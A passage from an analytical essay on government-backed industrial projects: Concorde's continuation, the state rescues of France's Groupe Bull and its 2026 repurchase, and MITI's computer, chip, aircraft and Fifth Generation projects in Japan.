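Kelsey's archival work supports the second reason better than the first. The Treasury had predicted rising costs and poor sales since 1962, so the engineers never had a monopoly on this information. But each department gave the Cabinet a single view, and sceptics in one ministry often did not know about those in another. Parliament knew even less. In 1967 the minister John Stonehouse refused to tell MPs what each aircraft would cost to build (Hansard 1967). In 1970 officials reported the bad news to their ministers, who kept it from the rest of the Cabinet, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's model of capture an agency hides what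 it knows from politicians.

### Why it continued

The treaty best explains the decisions of the 1960s, when ministers who wanted to leave the project stayed because leaving would probably have meant paying damages. It cannot explain the decision in 1974, because the legal advice had changed by then.

Prestige was a reason to continue throughout. Tony Benn, the industry minister in 1974, told the Cabinet that Britain made nothing else that was so much better than its competitors. Michell remembered that public affection for Concorde seemed to grow as its costs rose. Ministers also saw the project as proof that Britain was a good European partner while it was trying to join the European Economic Community. By 1970, however, Foreign Office officials thought that withdrawing from Concorde would do little harm to the negotiations.

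Jobs probably mattered less. About 21,000 people in Britain were working on Concorde in April 1974, according to a speech in Hansard (1974). But officials had argued in 1970 that skilled workers would soon find other jobs, many in industries that exported more. Michell ranked employment below Europe and technological leadership as a motive. Jobs influenced the project largely through Benn, who represented Bristol, where the British Concordes were built. London Review of Books' *Love that Bird* describes him asking the chief test pilot to take about fifty aerospace union representatives for a flight.

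The engineers set a target that left almost no room for error. Half the weight of a loaded Concorde was fuel, and only 6% was passengers and cargo. As the aircraft grew heavier, it needed a larger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The resulting bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a stronger structure to carry the fuel, and then a still larger wheel. Gardner said redesigns like this made each aircraft cost about four times as much to build as planned.

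Nobody had tested with equal care whether airlines wanted such an aircraft. The planners assumed that passengers would always pay for speed, and they compared Concorde with the airliners of the early 1960s, but it entered service competing with the Boeing 747, which cost far less to run per seat. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British manufacturer, used the history of other projects to predict Concorde's weight and came within about 1% of the final figure. He also forecast much higher costs than the company expected. Champion said the managing director told him to tear up the paper.

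The effect of past spending is harder to isolate. People often treat money already spent as a reason to continue, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. But finishing can be right if the remaining cost is low enough, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. The April 1974 speech in the House of Lords included both arguments. It cited eleven years of joint work, which was irrelevant to the decision, and the parts already made for the sixteen aircraft, which reduced the remaining cost.

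A government estimate from that year, in Hansard, suggests that finishing was no longer very expensive, at least in foreign currency. Compared with cancelling, completing the sixteen would worsen the balance of payments by about £30 million if no more were sold, or improve it by £10 million if five more went abroad. The estimate did not include what the same workers and factories might have produced instead. Even so, it makes 1974 a poor example of the fallacy. The costly mistake was to keep going in 1970, after officials had warned that more spending would make the project harder to stop.

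### How far the defence goes

Concorde's defenders say it taught European firms to build large airliners together. Guy Smith, who sold its engines, argued that France used the project to equip its industry, and that British firms taught the French how to support a major airliner in service. He said both later helped Airbus. This is plausible, but most of the people who make the case worked on Concorde. Kelsey cites a 1971 survey of Concorde's suppliers, which found that most had done fairly routine work for the project.

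Any such benefit also went mainly to France, which backed both Concorde and Airbus. The British government left the Airbus programme in 1969 but stayed with Concorde. In December 1970 it refused to fund the BAC 3-11, a British wide-body airliner, partly because it could not afford it as well as Concorde. Kelsey found that officials had thought the BAC 3-11 was the better project for the industry.

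The other common defence is that American landing restrictions were to blame, but Pan American and TWA withdrew three years before New York banned Concorde in March 1976. The ban lasted until the airlines flying Concorde won in court in 1977, and losing the New York route would have ended the service. *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019), a post on the British government's history blog, blames the 1973 oil crisis and worries about the sonic boom. The oil crisis began that October, nine months after Pan American and TWA withdrew. The boom is a better explanation, because airlines already knew that countries might not let Concorde fly supersonically over land.

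Derek John, the British manufacturer's marketing director, blamed delays and short range for the poor sales, and thought 50 or 60 sales had been possible. But Jock Lowe, who managed Concorde at British Airways, said airlines would have paid at most about £35 million for an aircraft that cost two or three times as much to build. Unless production costs had fallen steeply, every extra sale would have added to the loss.

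### Projects that governments did stop

The British files are good evidence that a treaty can make a project more expensive to stop and that ministers can hide advice they dislike. We cannot infer from them how often these things happen, because people study Concorde for its spectacular failure, and projects that governments drop early attract less attention.

Governments abandoned several other aircraft projects. In 1965 the Labour government that kept Concorde cancelled three British military aircraft. The United States gave up its own supersonic airliner in 1971, and France withdrew from a joint military jet with Britain without paying damages. Testing Seabright's claim that politicians seldom end a project before its failure becomes spectacular would therefore require counting all such projects, including the forgotten ones. Concorde itself would be hard to classify. In the mid-1960s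 planners expected to build 150, and the factories could produce three a month, but production stopped at sixteen, a decision Kelsey regards as a cancellation in disguise.

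## Groupe Bull and Europe's state-backed computer makers

Groupe Bull was France's national champion in computers. The French state nationalised it in 1982, gave up control in the 1990s, rescued it in the 2000s and bought part of it back in March 2026. Britain and France could end Concorde by finishing the last aircraft, but a government that wanted to stop paying for Bull had to be willing to let it fail, because the company had tens of thousands of employees and many customers who relied on its machines.

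### From the Plan Calcul to nationalisation

The Compagnie des Machines Bull made punched-card equipment in the 1930s and computers from the 1950s. It ran short of money, and in 1964 the American company General Electric took control, which left France without a large computer maker of its own. In May 1965 the US government refused an export licence for a powerful computer that the CEA, France's Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to buy. Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a historian's slides, lists the refusal among several American restrictions on help for France's nuclear forces.

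After these two shocks, the government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 and built a new company, CII, out of smaller French computer firms. The plan did little for the CEA, because CII was meant to make mid-range business computers and the project for a very large one stayed vague. France got large computers from abroad anyway. By 1969 it had 148 of them, more than any other European country, and the American maker Control Data had 32 machines there.

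CII therefore had to win ordinary business customers from IBM, and it could not rely on state orders either. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, by the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn, describes how IBM stayed strong in much of the government-controlled sector. CII's public orders depended partly on which state customers were able to refuse. Air force officers argued that changing their signal-handling system would endanger national security, and the government let them keep IBM, but it made civilian air traffic control switch to CII's incompatible machines.

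Officials had better results with peripherals, such as printers and disk drives, where they used open tenders. In *Les périphériques, un objet central*, Mounier-Kuhn finds that the tenders kept several suppliers competing, and that SPERAC, the closest the field had to a national champion, did not last long.

In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, a consortium that planned to sell one compatible range of computers across Europe. Unidata addressed a weakness of national champions, because no European country had a home market as large as IBM's. But the partners were rivals, and one of CII's main shareholders competed with Siemens in electrical equipment. In 1975 the French government withdrew CII from Unidata and chose to merge it with Honeywell-Bull, the former Bull, which General Electric had sold to Honeywell. Unidata collapsed, Philips gave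 up large computers, and Siemens later turned to Fujitsu for its biggest machines.

The Socialist government elected in 1981 nationalised the merged company the following year. This gave the state ownership of Bull, which it had spent sixteen years trying to build a replacement for.

Britain dealt with ICL differently. The government had supported ICL with research money and preference in public purchasing since the 1968 merger, and in 1981 it guaranteed £200 million of bank loans to keep the company alive. New managers bought chip technology from Fujitsu instead of developing all of it themselves. A British electronics firm took ICL over in 1984, and Fujitsu bought 80% of it in 1990. After that, Britain no longer had a national champion to finance. The comparison with Bull makes Britain's approach look somewhat better than it was, because ICL had returned to profit before Fujitsu bought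 it, and Bull was much harder to sell.

### What the state paid

European Union law requires a government to notify the European Commission of planned state aid and to wait for approval before paying it. The Commission can approve aid to a failing firm if a restructuring plan should make the firm viable and the harm to competitors is limited. The Commission's decisions on Bull are the best public record of what the company received.

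By the end of 1992, Bull had not made a net profit since 1988, its sales had fallen from 35 billion to 30 billion francs in two years, and its debts were about 27 times its shareholders' funds, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 October 1994* (1994). The state advanced Bull 2.5 billion francs in February 1993, before the company's majority shareholders had adopted a restructuring plan. That December the state announced another 8.6 billion, with 7 billion to come from the state and the rest from France Télécom, the state telephone company.

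The table adds up the aid, using the euro equivalents in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 November 2002* (2003).

| Period | Form of aid | Billion francs | Million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Capital | 4.00 | 609 |
| Approved 1992 | Research and development | 2.68 | 408 |
| February 1993 | Advance on capital | 2.50 | 381 |
| 1993–94 | Capital | 8.60 | 1,311 |
| 2001–02 | Loan, in effect written off under the 2004 decision | – | 450 |
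| Total | | 17.78, plus the loan | 3,159 |

This total of about €3.2 billion ignores inflation and leaves out everything before 1991. In 1993 the industry minister said in a written reply that Bull had received 13.5 billion francs of capital between nationalisation and the end of 1992 (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 7003*). Replacing the 4 billion francs in the first row with that figure raises the total to about €4.6 billion.

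The question to the minister cited a much larger figure from a former chairman of Bull, who had put state aid to French computing at 42 billion francs (€6.4 billion), unadjusted for inflation, over the 25 years to 1992. The title of his book, roughly "Computing, Sick from the State", suggests that he was arguing against state involvement. The minister did not dispute the figure directly but objected that it covered several companies and mixed capital with research aid. None of these totals includes what public customers lost if they paid more for French machines or got worse ones.

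### One last time, twice

The minister promised in reply that the government would take part in a large recapitalisation of Bull "une dernière fois" (one last time). French officials repeated to the Commission in September 1994 that this was the last payment. When the Commission approved the money that October, the competition commissioner, Karel Van Miert, also stressed that it would be the last such award (Lambert and Gleeson, 1994, *Europe approves pounds 1.4bn French state aid for Bull*). ICL and the British government protested.

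France argued that the money was not aid, because liquidating Bull would cost the state more than recapitalising it. The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model reasons the same way. The European Commission rejected the calculation because France had counted all of Bull's debts as the state's own, although a shareholder in a limited company normally loses only the capital it has invested. Even if French law did make the state liable for more, a private investor in that position would have acted much earlier.

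France also pointed out that Siemens and Olivetti had supported their own loss-making computer businesses. The Commission replied that Olivetti had raised only about 1 billion francs from its shareholders, while Bull had received over 15 billion since 1991. It added that Siemens could use its computer division elsewhere in the group.

The Commission still approved the aid. Its independent consultant thought Bull could become viable if the state privatised it by the end of 1995. The treaty left ownership to national governments, so the Commission could not order a privatisation, but France had already promised one. The approval required France to carry out the restructuring plan, bring in an industrial partner or sell some of Bull's activities, and pay further aid only if it complied with Community law.

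France largely kept these promises, and Bull made a profit in 1995. NEC, Motorola and other companies bought shares, and Bull listed on the stock exchange in 1997. Its workforce fell from 44,500 in 1990 to 11,500 in 1999. But the state and France Télécom kept stakes. When Bull began losing money again and its banks withdrew their credit, it asked the government for help.

In November 2001 the European Commission learned "from several sources" that France was planning to lend Bull €100 million. France paid the money on 2 January 2002 and formally notified the Commission of the loan ten weeks later. It eventually lent Bull €450 million. The Commission found that France had broken the notification rule but approved the loan, on condition that Bull repaid it by June 2003. The Commission also barred any restructuring aid before 31 December 2004 under its "one time, last time" rule, which normally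 prevents a firm from receiving such aid twice within ten years.

Bull missed the deadline, and in November 2003 the Commission took France to the European Court of Justice. Three months later France proposed that, once Bull had repaid the loan with interest, the state would pay Bull exactly the same amount, €517 million. In return the state would receive 23.5% of Bull's pre-tax profit for eight years, which France valued at €50–60 million. The state would thus give up about 90% of its claim. The earliest payment date was 31 December 2004, the day the ban ran out.

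The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 December 2004* (2005) acknowledges that this date was a mistake. The earlier restructuring had run until the end of 1995, so the ten years were not yet over. The Commission approved the aid anyway, under an exception for exceptional and unforeseeable circumstances that are not the firm's fault. It said the scale of the 2001 technology crash qualified. But in the same decision it blamed Bull's difficulties "above all" on poor technological choices and on markets in which Bull was unsuccessful. Those were the company's own decisions, so the exception looks generous.

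The Commission's state-aid control was much better at exposing the aid to Bull than at stopping it. The Commission refuted France's arguments in 1994, and its published decisions show how much France paid from 1991 onwards. It also ordered France to suspend the aid in January 1994, and France held back the last 3.1 billion francs until the Commission gave its approval. But the Commission did not refuse aid to Bull in any of these decisions. Each time, France had already paid much of the money, and recovering it from a company that could not borrow would probably have caused a bankruptcy that few officials in Brussels would have wanted to be responsible for.

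Bull's history most clearly supports one of economic theory's predictions about national champions, that aid can continue past the date when a government has promised to end it. It is harder to tell whether Bull's managers expected a rescue and took more risks because of it, as they would under a soft budget constraint. About seven years passed between the two rounds of aid, and Bull sold businesses and cut jobs throughout.

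### Faithful customers and old machines

Bull's mainframes ran an operating system called GCOS, which descended from a General Electric design. Customers who wanted to switch to another maker's machines faced years of rewriting their GCOS programs. Public bodies made up 40% of Bull's customers in the early 2000s. In 2004 the European Commission described the GCOS machines already installed as an important "cash cow" and noted that Bull's plan concentrated on government, defence and telecommunications, the sectors with the most faithful customers.

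Customers like these gave Bull a reason to keep the old machines going. Bull owned the technology in its GCOS mainframes, so it could earn a higher margin on them than on servers built from standard parts, which had many competitors. When a customer switched to those servers, Bull made less money per sale. Its gross margin fell from 37% of sales in 1992 to between 21% and 25% in 2000–02, while its spending on research, sales and administration exceeded that margin by about €100 million a year.

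Bull tried to leave mainframes. In 1989 it bought Zenith Data Systems, an American maker of personal computers, and it sold machines running Unix, an operating system that many manufacturers used. Much of its trouble in the early 1990s came from these newer businesses, and Zenith lost more money than any other part of the group. Ten years later Bull invested heavily in internet services and lost money again. It saw the market changing but repeatedly failed to win customers who were free to choose someone else. Decades of guaranteed public orders may have left it poorly prepared to compete for them, although the Commission did not test this explanation in its decisions.

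Companies with less state support struggled too. France told the Commission in 2002 that ICL, Siemens, Nixdorf, Olivetti and Philips had all closed or sold their mainframe businesses. Even IBM lost money in 1991 and 1992, though it restructured without new money from its shareholders. So the decline of the mainframe explains much of Bull's trouble, and state money mainly explains why Bull stayed in the business longer than other European makers.

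Bull's case only partly supports Seabright's guess that champions would have kept everyone on mainframes. Bull still relied on mainframes in 2004, but it had never dominated the market. It had about 3% of European server sales, and customers who wanted something newer could buy it from American firms.

### Supercomputers, Atos and the return to the state

Bull survived because the state came to need supercomputers. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and has since relied almost entirely on computer simulation to assess its warheads. From the 2000s Bull and the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, developed supercomputers together and shared the research costs. The CEA was a demanding customer, and Bull could use what it learned in products for other buyers. The state's share of the research spending fell from 50% to about 20%, according to the Sénat's *Atos* (2024), an inquiry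 by the upper house of the French parliament.

Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, dates the relationship to the 1980s, when he says the United States stopped shipping supercomputers to the CEA. The Sénat mentions only delays to some deliveries in 1981 and says French simulation relied on American machines in its early days. The later date is more plausible, and it means the state was not paying for the supercomputer business in 1982 or 1993.

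Atos, a French computer services group, bought Bull in 2014. Atos was then buying one company after another, and its gross debt rose from €590 million in 2008 to €4.9 billion in 2022. It was also slow to prepare for public cloud computing, in which customers rent capacity from firms such as Amazon. It had six chief executives in succession after 2019, and its share price fell by more than 97% in four years. These problems had little to do with supercomputers, but the machines that France needed for its nuclear weapons now belonged to a group that might go bankrupt.

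The state owned no shares in Atos and had no seat on its board. The Sénat criticised the government for acting late and proposed that the state buy a stake, fund more of the supercomputer research and keep all existing public contracts with the group. The last proposal would have repeated an old mistake, since a supplier that can't lose its public customers has less reason to serve them well.

In December 2024, creditors exchanged €2.9 billion of Atos's debt for shares (Atos, *Successful closing of the financial restructuring*, 2024). The state then negotiated for the supercomputer business alone. It completed the purchase on 31 March 2026 for up to €404 million, including €104 million in contingent payments (Atos, 2026). The sale left out a video-analysis business that had earned more than a third of the operating margin of the activities first considered for sale (Atos, 2025). The new company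 took back the name Bull. It has about 3,000 employees and had revenue of about €720 million in 2025, up 16% from 2024.

Orders have grown quickly since then. In October 2026 Bull reopened its factory in Angers after an €80 million expansion that doubled output to twelve racks (cabinets of processors) a month. Tuoi Tre News' *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Le Roux as saying Bull has won 15 of the 18 tenders held by EuroHPC, the EU body that helps pay for Europe's supercomputers. Bull built JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first exascale machine, which can do more than a billion billion calculations a second. It is now building Alice Recoque for France, at a cost of €554 million to the French government and the EU, and the €388 million LUMI-AI for Finland and five partner countries.

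### Whether survival changes the verdict

Bull looks better in 2026 than it did in 2004, but mostly on one of the possible measures of success.

Bull has become much more competitive. It now wins tenders against Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which it could not have done with a GCOS mainframe. But nearly all its large orders still come from public bodies, some of which have a political interest in buying from a European maker. Airbus's choice of Bull is better evidence that its computers are competitive, because Airbus has to compete with Boeing and gains nothing from a poor computer, though the French state owns part of Airbus too. More sales to private companies, or outside Europe, would strengthen that evidence.

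For taxpayers, the conclusion hardly changes. The state gave Bull about €3.2 billion between 1991 and 2004, then paid again in 2026 to buy back part of the company that this aid had kept alive. Even at the full price of €404 million, that part is worth about an eighth of the earlier aid, before adjusting for inflation. The overall gain to France is harder to judge, because nobody knows what Bull's engineers would have done if the company had closed in 1993. Some might have started small specialist firms like those that did well under the open tenders for peripherals.

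Bull's survival matters most for security of supply. France needs supercomputers for its nuclear weapons, and Bull runs the only factory in Europe dedicated to building supercomputers. That is a good argument for the partnership with the CEA, which was also fairly cheap. Research spending came to about €500 million over seven years, so a state share of 20% would be about €100 million. By contrast, in 1993 and 1994 the state and France Télécom put in nearly €1.7 billion to save Bull, which then made mainframes, personal computers and much else.

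The 2004 rescue has a better claim to some of the credit, since Bull might otherwise have failed before the partnership had produced much, though the CEA might have found another way to keep the engineers it needed. But the rescue's benefit to scientific computing played almost no part in the decision. France barely mentioned the field when it asked for approval, and Bull's plan depended on servers using Intel's Itanium chips, which forecasters expected to generate €8 billion of sales in 2008 but which never caught on.

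The supply is not fully secure either. JUPITER runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, and AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026) reports that AMD, also American, will contribute to Alice Recoque. Bull says that European components make up 70% of the machines it is building, up from 20–30% five years ago. But it still relies on American processors, which it would struggle to replace if the United States refused to sell them, as it refused to sell France a computer in 1965.

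## Japan's ministry-guided firms: successes, failures and defiance

France and Japan both tried in the 1960s to build a computer industry that could compete with IBM. France had to rescue Bull several times, while Japan's Fujitsu grew strong enough to buy Britain's ICL. The Japanese government gave its computer makers many of the same kinds of help as France did, but spread it over several rival companies, often as a second choice. MITI, the ministry that ran industrial policy from 1949 until 2001, tended to propose a single national company first and settle for something looser when the firms or the finance ministry refused.

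### How MITI worked

In the 1950s MITI's strongest tool was foreign currency. The government took in all the foreign exchange the country earned and drew up a budget for spending it. Okazaki writes in *Industrial Policy in Japan* that 70–80% of that budget went on goods that firms could import only if officials allotted them the currency. Allotments were valuable because scarce imports sold for more in Japan than they cost abroad. MITI tied allotments to exports and to investment in new equipment, which gave firms a reason to do more of both. The system ended in the early 1960s, when Japan opened its markets to more imports.

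MITI controlled licences for foreign technology, so its officials had to guess which firms would make good use of a patent. In the 1950s it tried to stop the small company that later became Sony from buying semiconductor manufacturing rights from Western Electric, but the company persisted and got its licence, according to economist Benjamin Powell's entry on Japan in Econlib, an online economics library.

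Cheap loans came through the Japan Development Bank, which the government founded in 1951 and funded largely from household savings at the post office. In 1949, more than half of Japan's steel rolling-mill capacity dated from before the war with China that began in 1937. MITI arranged both loans from the bank and the foreign currency steelmakers needed to import modern mills, and by the 1960s Japan was exporting enough steel to cause friction with the United States.

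MITI could also let competitors cooperate in ways that antitrust law normally forbids. After the 1973 oil crisis left many factories idle, laws passed in 1978 and 1983 let firms in depressed industries agree on plans to scrap equipment. The first law covered 14 industries and the second covered 26. MITI approved the plans and supported them with loans and tax relief.

Much of the ministry's influence had no legal basis. Officials told companies what they wanted, a practice known as administrative guidance, and a company that refused might have trouble getting its next permit. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal Industries rejected the share of a production cut that MITI had assigned it. The ministry threatened to limit its imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave way.

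Senior officials usually retired in their early fifties, and many then took posts in companies they had overseen, a practice the Japanese call *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Hirai Tomisaburō, MITI's top civil servant in the mid-1950s, later became president of Nippon Steel. Officials had to wait two years before joining a firm closely connected with their last job, but they could apply for an exemption. The practice helped MITI because a retired official could explain the ministry's wishes to the company. It could also make serving officials reluctant to offend a future employer, as in Laffont and Tirole's model of capture. Showing that this happened requires evidence, beyond the hiring itself, of how officials treated the firm. There is more such evidence for nuclear power than for the manufacturers MITI promoted.

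### Johnson and the critics

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson made MITI famous abroad with *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), which called Japan a "developmental state", one that puts economic growth ahead of its other aims. In Johnson's account, politicians left the details to a small, very able civil service and shielded it from interest groups, and MITI led the effort. Johnson thought the best policies worked through private companies and kept them competing, and did not think officials had replaced the market.

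The book is mainly a history of the ministry. It shows that officials intervened a great deal, and the economy grew fast, but such a history cannot show how fast Japan would have grown without the ministry.

Powell thinks MITI did more harm than good. Japan's output grew by 9.6% a year from 1952 to 1971, which Powell attributes to low taxes, light regulation and high saving. Domestic savings averaged 36% of national income from 1960 to 1971, against about 16% in the United States. Sony and the car industry succeeded against MITI's wishes, and Powell argues that the industries MITI promoted might have done just as well without it.

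That objection is fair, but it also applies to Powell's own explanation, since nobody knows how postwar Japan would have grown with high taxes and low savings. Powell also cites an index that ranked Japan as the world's seventh-freest economy in 1970. By then the currency controls had been gone for several years, so the ranking doesn't show how free the economy was in the 1950s, when MITI was most powerful.

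Katsuro Sakoh went further, denying that there was clear evidence of administrative guidance or that the Japan Development Bank had favoured particular industries. K. Ali Akkemik, whose survey Nintil's *MITI and Japanese industrial policy, a bibliographical summary* quotes at length, calls this too simple. Akkemik gives private firms most of the credit and describes MITI as a facilitator that acted as a guide in the early years. This view fits the history better than either extreme, because the economy kept growing quickly after MITI lost its strongest tool in the early 1960s. But too much changed in the economy at once to isolate the effect of one ministry, so single projects are easier to judge.

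### Eight projects compared

| Project | Aim | Public money | Rivalry among Japanese firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers, 1960–76 | Catch up with IBM | Research subsidies, support for leasing, public orders | Six or seven makers, later in three groups | Outsold foreign makers at home from 1968 |
| VLSI chip consortium, 1976–79 | Make much denser chips | About ¥30 billion of ¥70 billion | Five firms shared research and competed in sales | Firms led the world in memory chips in the 1980s |
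| Car mergers, 1960s | Fewer, larger makers | Mainly protection from imports | Strong | Most firms refused, and Honda entered |
| YS-11 airliner, 1959–73 | Build a Japanese airliner | Over half the maker's capital | None | Entered service at a heavy loss |
| SpaceJet, 2008–23 | Build a regional jet | About ¥50 billion of roughly ¥1 trillion | None | Cancelled before any delivery |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Lead the world in AI | About ¥54 billion | Firms lent staff to one laboratory | Research machines, no successful product |
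| Elpida, 1999–2012 | Keep a Japanese maker of memory chips | ¥30 billion of shares, plus loans | None left | Bankrupt, then sold to an American firm |
| Rapidus, 2022– | Make the most advanced chips in Japan | About ¥2.6 trillion so far | None | No commercial production yet |

### Computers and chips

In 1960 IBM held the patents that any computer maker needed, and it wanted permission to take its profits out of Japan. MITI granted permission in exchange for giving Japanese manufacturers access to the patents on equal terms, and IBM also agreed to wait two years before making computers in Japan. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) describes what MITI tried next.

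MITI proposed putting all computer production into one state-sponsored company. It favored large firms, and the finance ministry did not want to pay several firms to do the same thing. The manufacturers objected strongly and the proposal collapsed. MITI then took on supporting research and helping to finance sales, while the firms designed and built their own machines in competition with one another.

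To support sales, seven manufacturers set up a leasing company, JECC, in 1961 under MITI's guidance. IBM rented out its computers and could afford to wait years for its money, but the Japanese firms could not. JECC bought their computers, paid at once and leased the machines to users. When a lease ended, the manufacturer had to buy the machine back at its remaining value on JECC's books, so a firm that made a poor computer still bore the cost later.

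MITI gave NEC, Fujitsu and Oki up to ¥350 million to develop a large computer together. The machine never went on sale, but each firm learned what the other two knew, which Shimamoto thinks made them compete harder afterwards. In 1971 the finance ministry again objected to paying many firms, so MITI sorted the six remaining computer makers into three pairs, and the government set aside ¥34.1 billion over three years. The pairs finished their new models on schedule.

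Foreign machines made up 79% of the value of computers delivered in Japan in 1961, but Japanese makers outsold foreign ones from 1968, partly because they were protected. In 1963 the national universities had twenty Japanese computers and one foreign one. Better evidence that Japanese makers could compete came after Japan finished removing its restrictions on computer imports and foreign investment in the industry in April 1976. The surge of foreign machines that some people had feared did not arrive.

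The VLSI (very large-scale integration) project, which began the same year, aimed to pack far more circuits onto a chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked on common problems, such as how to draw finer lines on silicon, and each then designed and sold its own chips. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the world market for memory chips. The consortium probably saved them some duplicated research, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed because the same companies were investing heavily in chips with their own money.

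The main difference from France was the number of firms. A French official who doubted Bull's account of its costs had no other French firm of that size to compare it with. MITI could compare several Japanese firms, and customers could switch between them without buying from an American one.

Exports helped for a similar reason. A ministry can make a university buy a domestic computer, but it can't make a customer in Germany buy one. Officials can learn something about a firm's true costs from its sales abroad, without relying on what the firm tells them. They have to look at prices as well as quantities, because a subsidised firm can export at a loss.

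### Companies that refused

MITI also thought Japan had too many car makers. Powell says it tried to get ten of them to merge into two, Nissan and Toyota. In 1963 the ministry sponsored a bill that would have given it legal backing to reorganise the car industry and some others, but much of business and the banks disliked the bill and it never passed. Honda, then a motorcycle maker, brought out its first small truck and its first sports car that year, partly to be in the market before any such law could keep it out. Nissan absorbed one smaller rival, Prince, in 1966, but most of the others stayed independent.

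If MITI had got its way, Honda would probably have become a car company much later or not at all, which reflects seriously on the ministry's judgment. But the industry still had government help, because Japan kept out most foreign cars until the mid-1960s, and Honda benefited from this along with other Japanese carmakers.

Petrochemical companies got round MITI's rules, and the result was worse. MITI had helped four large firms build plants for ethylene, the raw material for many plastics, and wanted to keep the number of producers small, but five more entered in the early 1960s. The ministry then raised the minimum size for a new plant to 100,000 tons a year in 1965 and 300,000 in 1967. The established firms supported the rule, and a former president of Mitsui Petrochemical remembered hoping that the cost would make newcomers "just back away".

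Instead, both the newcomers and the established firms built huge plants. Tonen got approval for a small plant for the stage of production that MITI regulated, built the unregulated stage much too large, and then asked permission to correct the imbalance. When demand fell in the 1970s, the industry had far too much capacity, and firms formed cartels to shut some of it down. Shimamoto blames the rule for investment that companies would not have made on their own. But the companies would surely have overbuilt somewhat anyway, because the industry's demand forecasts were as optimistic as the ministry's.

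### Single companies for airliners and memory chips

MITI got the single company it wanted in aircraft. In 1959 almost 90% of the industry's output went to the Japanese and American militaries, and the manufacturers were reluctant to risk their own money on an airliner, so they let the state take the lead. The Nihon Aircraft Manufacturing Corporation (NAMC), founded that year, designed and sold the YS-11, a propeller airliner. By fiscal 1967 the government had provided ¥4.2 billion of NAMC's ¥7.8 billion in capital.

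Six manufacturers built the aircraft's parts and together owned about a fifth of NAMC. NAMC covered their costs and added a profit, on the same terms as military work, so they gained nothing by cutting costs. They also didn't have to find buyers. NAMC opened a sales department with ten employees in February 1963, six months after the first flight. Japanese airlines avoided the aircraft where they could get a better one for less, and exports involved dumping and rebates without regard for profit.

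By fiscal 1969 NAMC had accumulated losses of ¥8.6 billion, more than its capital, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion in fiscal 1970. The manufacturers said they had only followed instructions and that the government should pay. Production ended in the early 1970s, and from 1975 the same firms made parts for Boeing.

Shimamoto concludes that state companies remove the incentive to do well. The contrast with computers supports this, particularly the difference in who paid when a product was unpopular. But Seabright's exception for aerospace may apply here, and Japan probably could not have supported several rival airliners.

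The SpaceJet's failure suggests that the industry itself was a large part of the problem. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a private company, launched this regional jet in 2008 and paid for most of it, so it had every reason to control costs and please customers. The jet first flew in 2015, but Mitsubishi kept postponing the first delivery, largely because it had underestimated the work of proving to regulators that the aircraft was safe. It cancelled the programme in February 2023. Mitsubishi had done no better than NAMC at building a profitable airliner, but it bore most of the loss itself and did not need a treaty partner's consent to stop.

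Elpida was also a single company, but MITI did not plan it from the start. NEC and Hitachi merged their memory-chip businesses to form it in 1999, as South Korean firms were taking over the market, and Mitsubishi Electric's memory business joined in 2003. This made Elpida Japan's only maker of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought ¥30 billion of its shares, with the government covering most of any loss. Memory prices then fell again, the yen rose, and Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012 with debts of about ¥450 billion.

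The government could have paid to rescue Elpida again, as France did with Bull, but it let the company fail. The American firm Micron bought Elpida in 2013 and still makes memory chips at its Hiroshima plant, with Japanese subsidies. Japan kept the factory and many of the skills, which may be a better result for a government worried about supply than another decade of rescues, although Micron now makes the decisions about the factory.

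### The Fifth Generation computer

The Fifth Generation project was MITI's attempt to lead the world in artificial intelligence. By 1979 the ministry had concluded that Japan was running out of foreign technology to copy. In its plans for the 1980s it wanted the country to move from "reaping" Western ideas to "sowing and cultivating" its own, as Okazaki recounts.

In 1982 MITI opened a research institute in Tokyo with engineers from Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi and other computer makers. They were to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and, in time, converse in ordinary language. They used logic programming, in which a programmer gives the machine facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Because this takes many steps, the engineers designed special hardware with hundreds of processors working on a problem at once.

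They built such machines, and software to run on them. But ordinary processors improved so fast that there was soon little reason to buy a special one, and writing down enough rules to capture what people know proved much harder than expected. The companies had been unenthusiastic from the beginning, and MITI had to pay nearly all the costs. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

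The project trained many researchers and cost less than Japan later put into a single chip company. Its weakness was that MITI had committed to one approach ten years ahead. With mainframes, officials could see what IBM was selling and ask firms to match it. Nobody had yet built a thinking machine for them to match, and the participating firms were not trying competing designs that might have shown MITI its approach was wrong. The announcement also alarmed other governments. Britain and the United States started their own computing programmes in 1983, partly in response, so Japan would have had to defend any lead against better-funded rivals.

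### Rapidus

Shinji Fukukawa, MITI's top civil servant from 1986 to 1988, called the 1983 law on depressed industries the last policy aimed at individual industries. MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), now has a policy aimed at one company, Rapidus. Eight large firms, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make chips to order for other companies. The chips are to be of the 2-nanometre generation, the most advanced now in production.

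METI cares about semiconductors because Japan's share of the world market has fallen from about half to less than 10%, according to the ministry's slides for an expert committee, *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026). METI blames trade friction with the United States, slow adoption of digital technology at home, and Japan's insistence on doing everything itself. Rapidus partly corrects that last mistake, since it licensed its basic technology from IBM.

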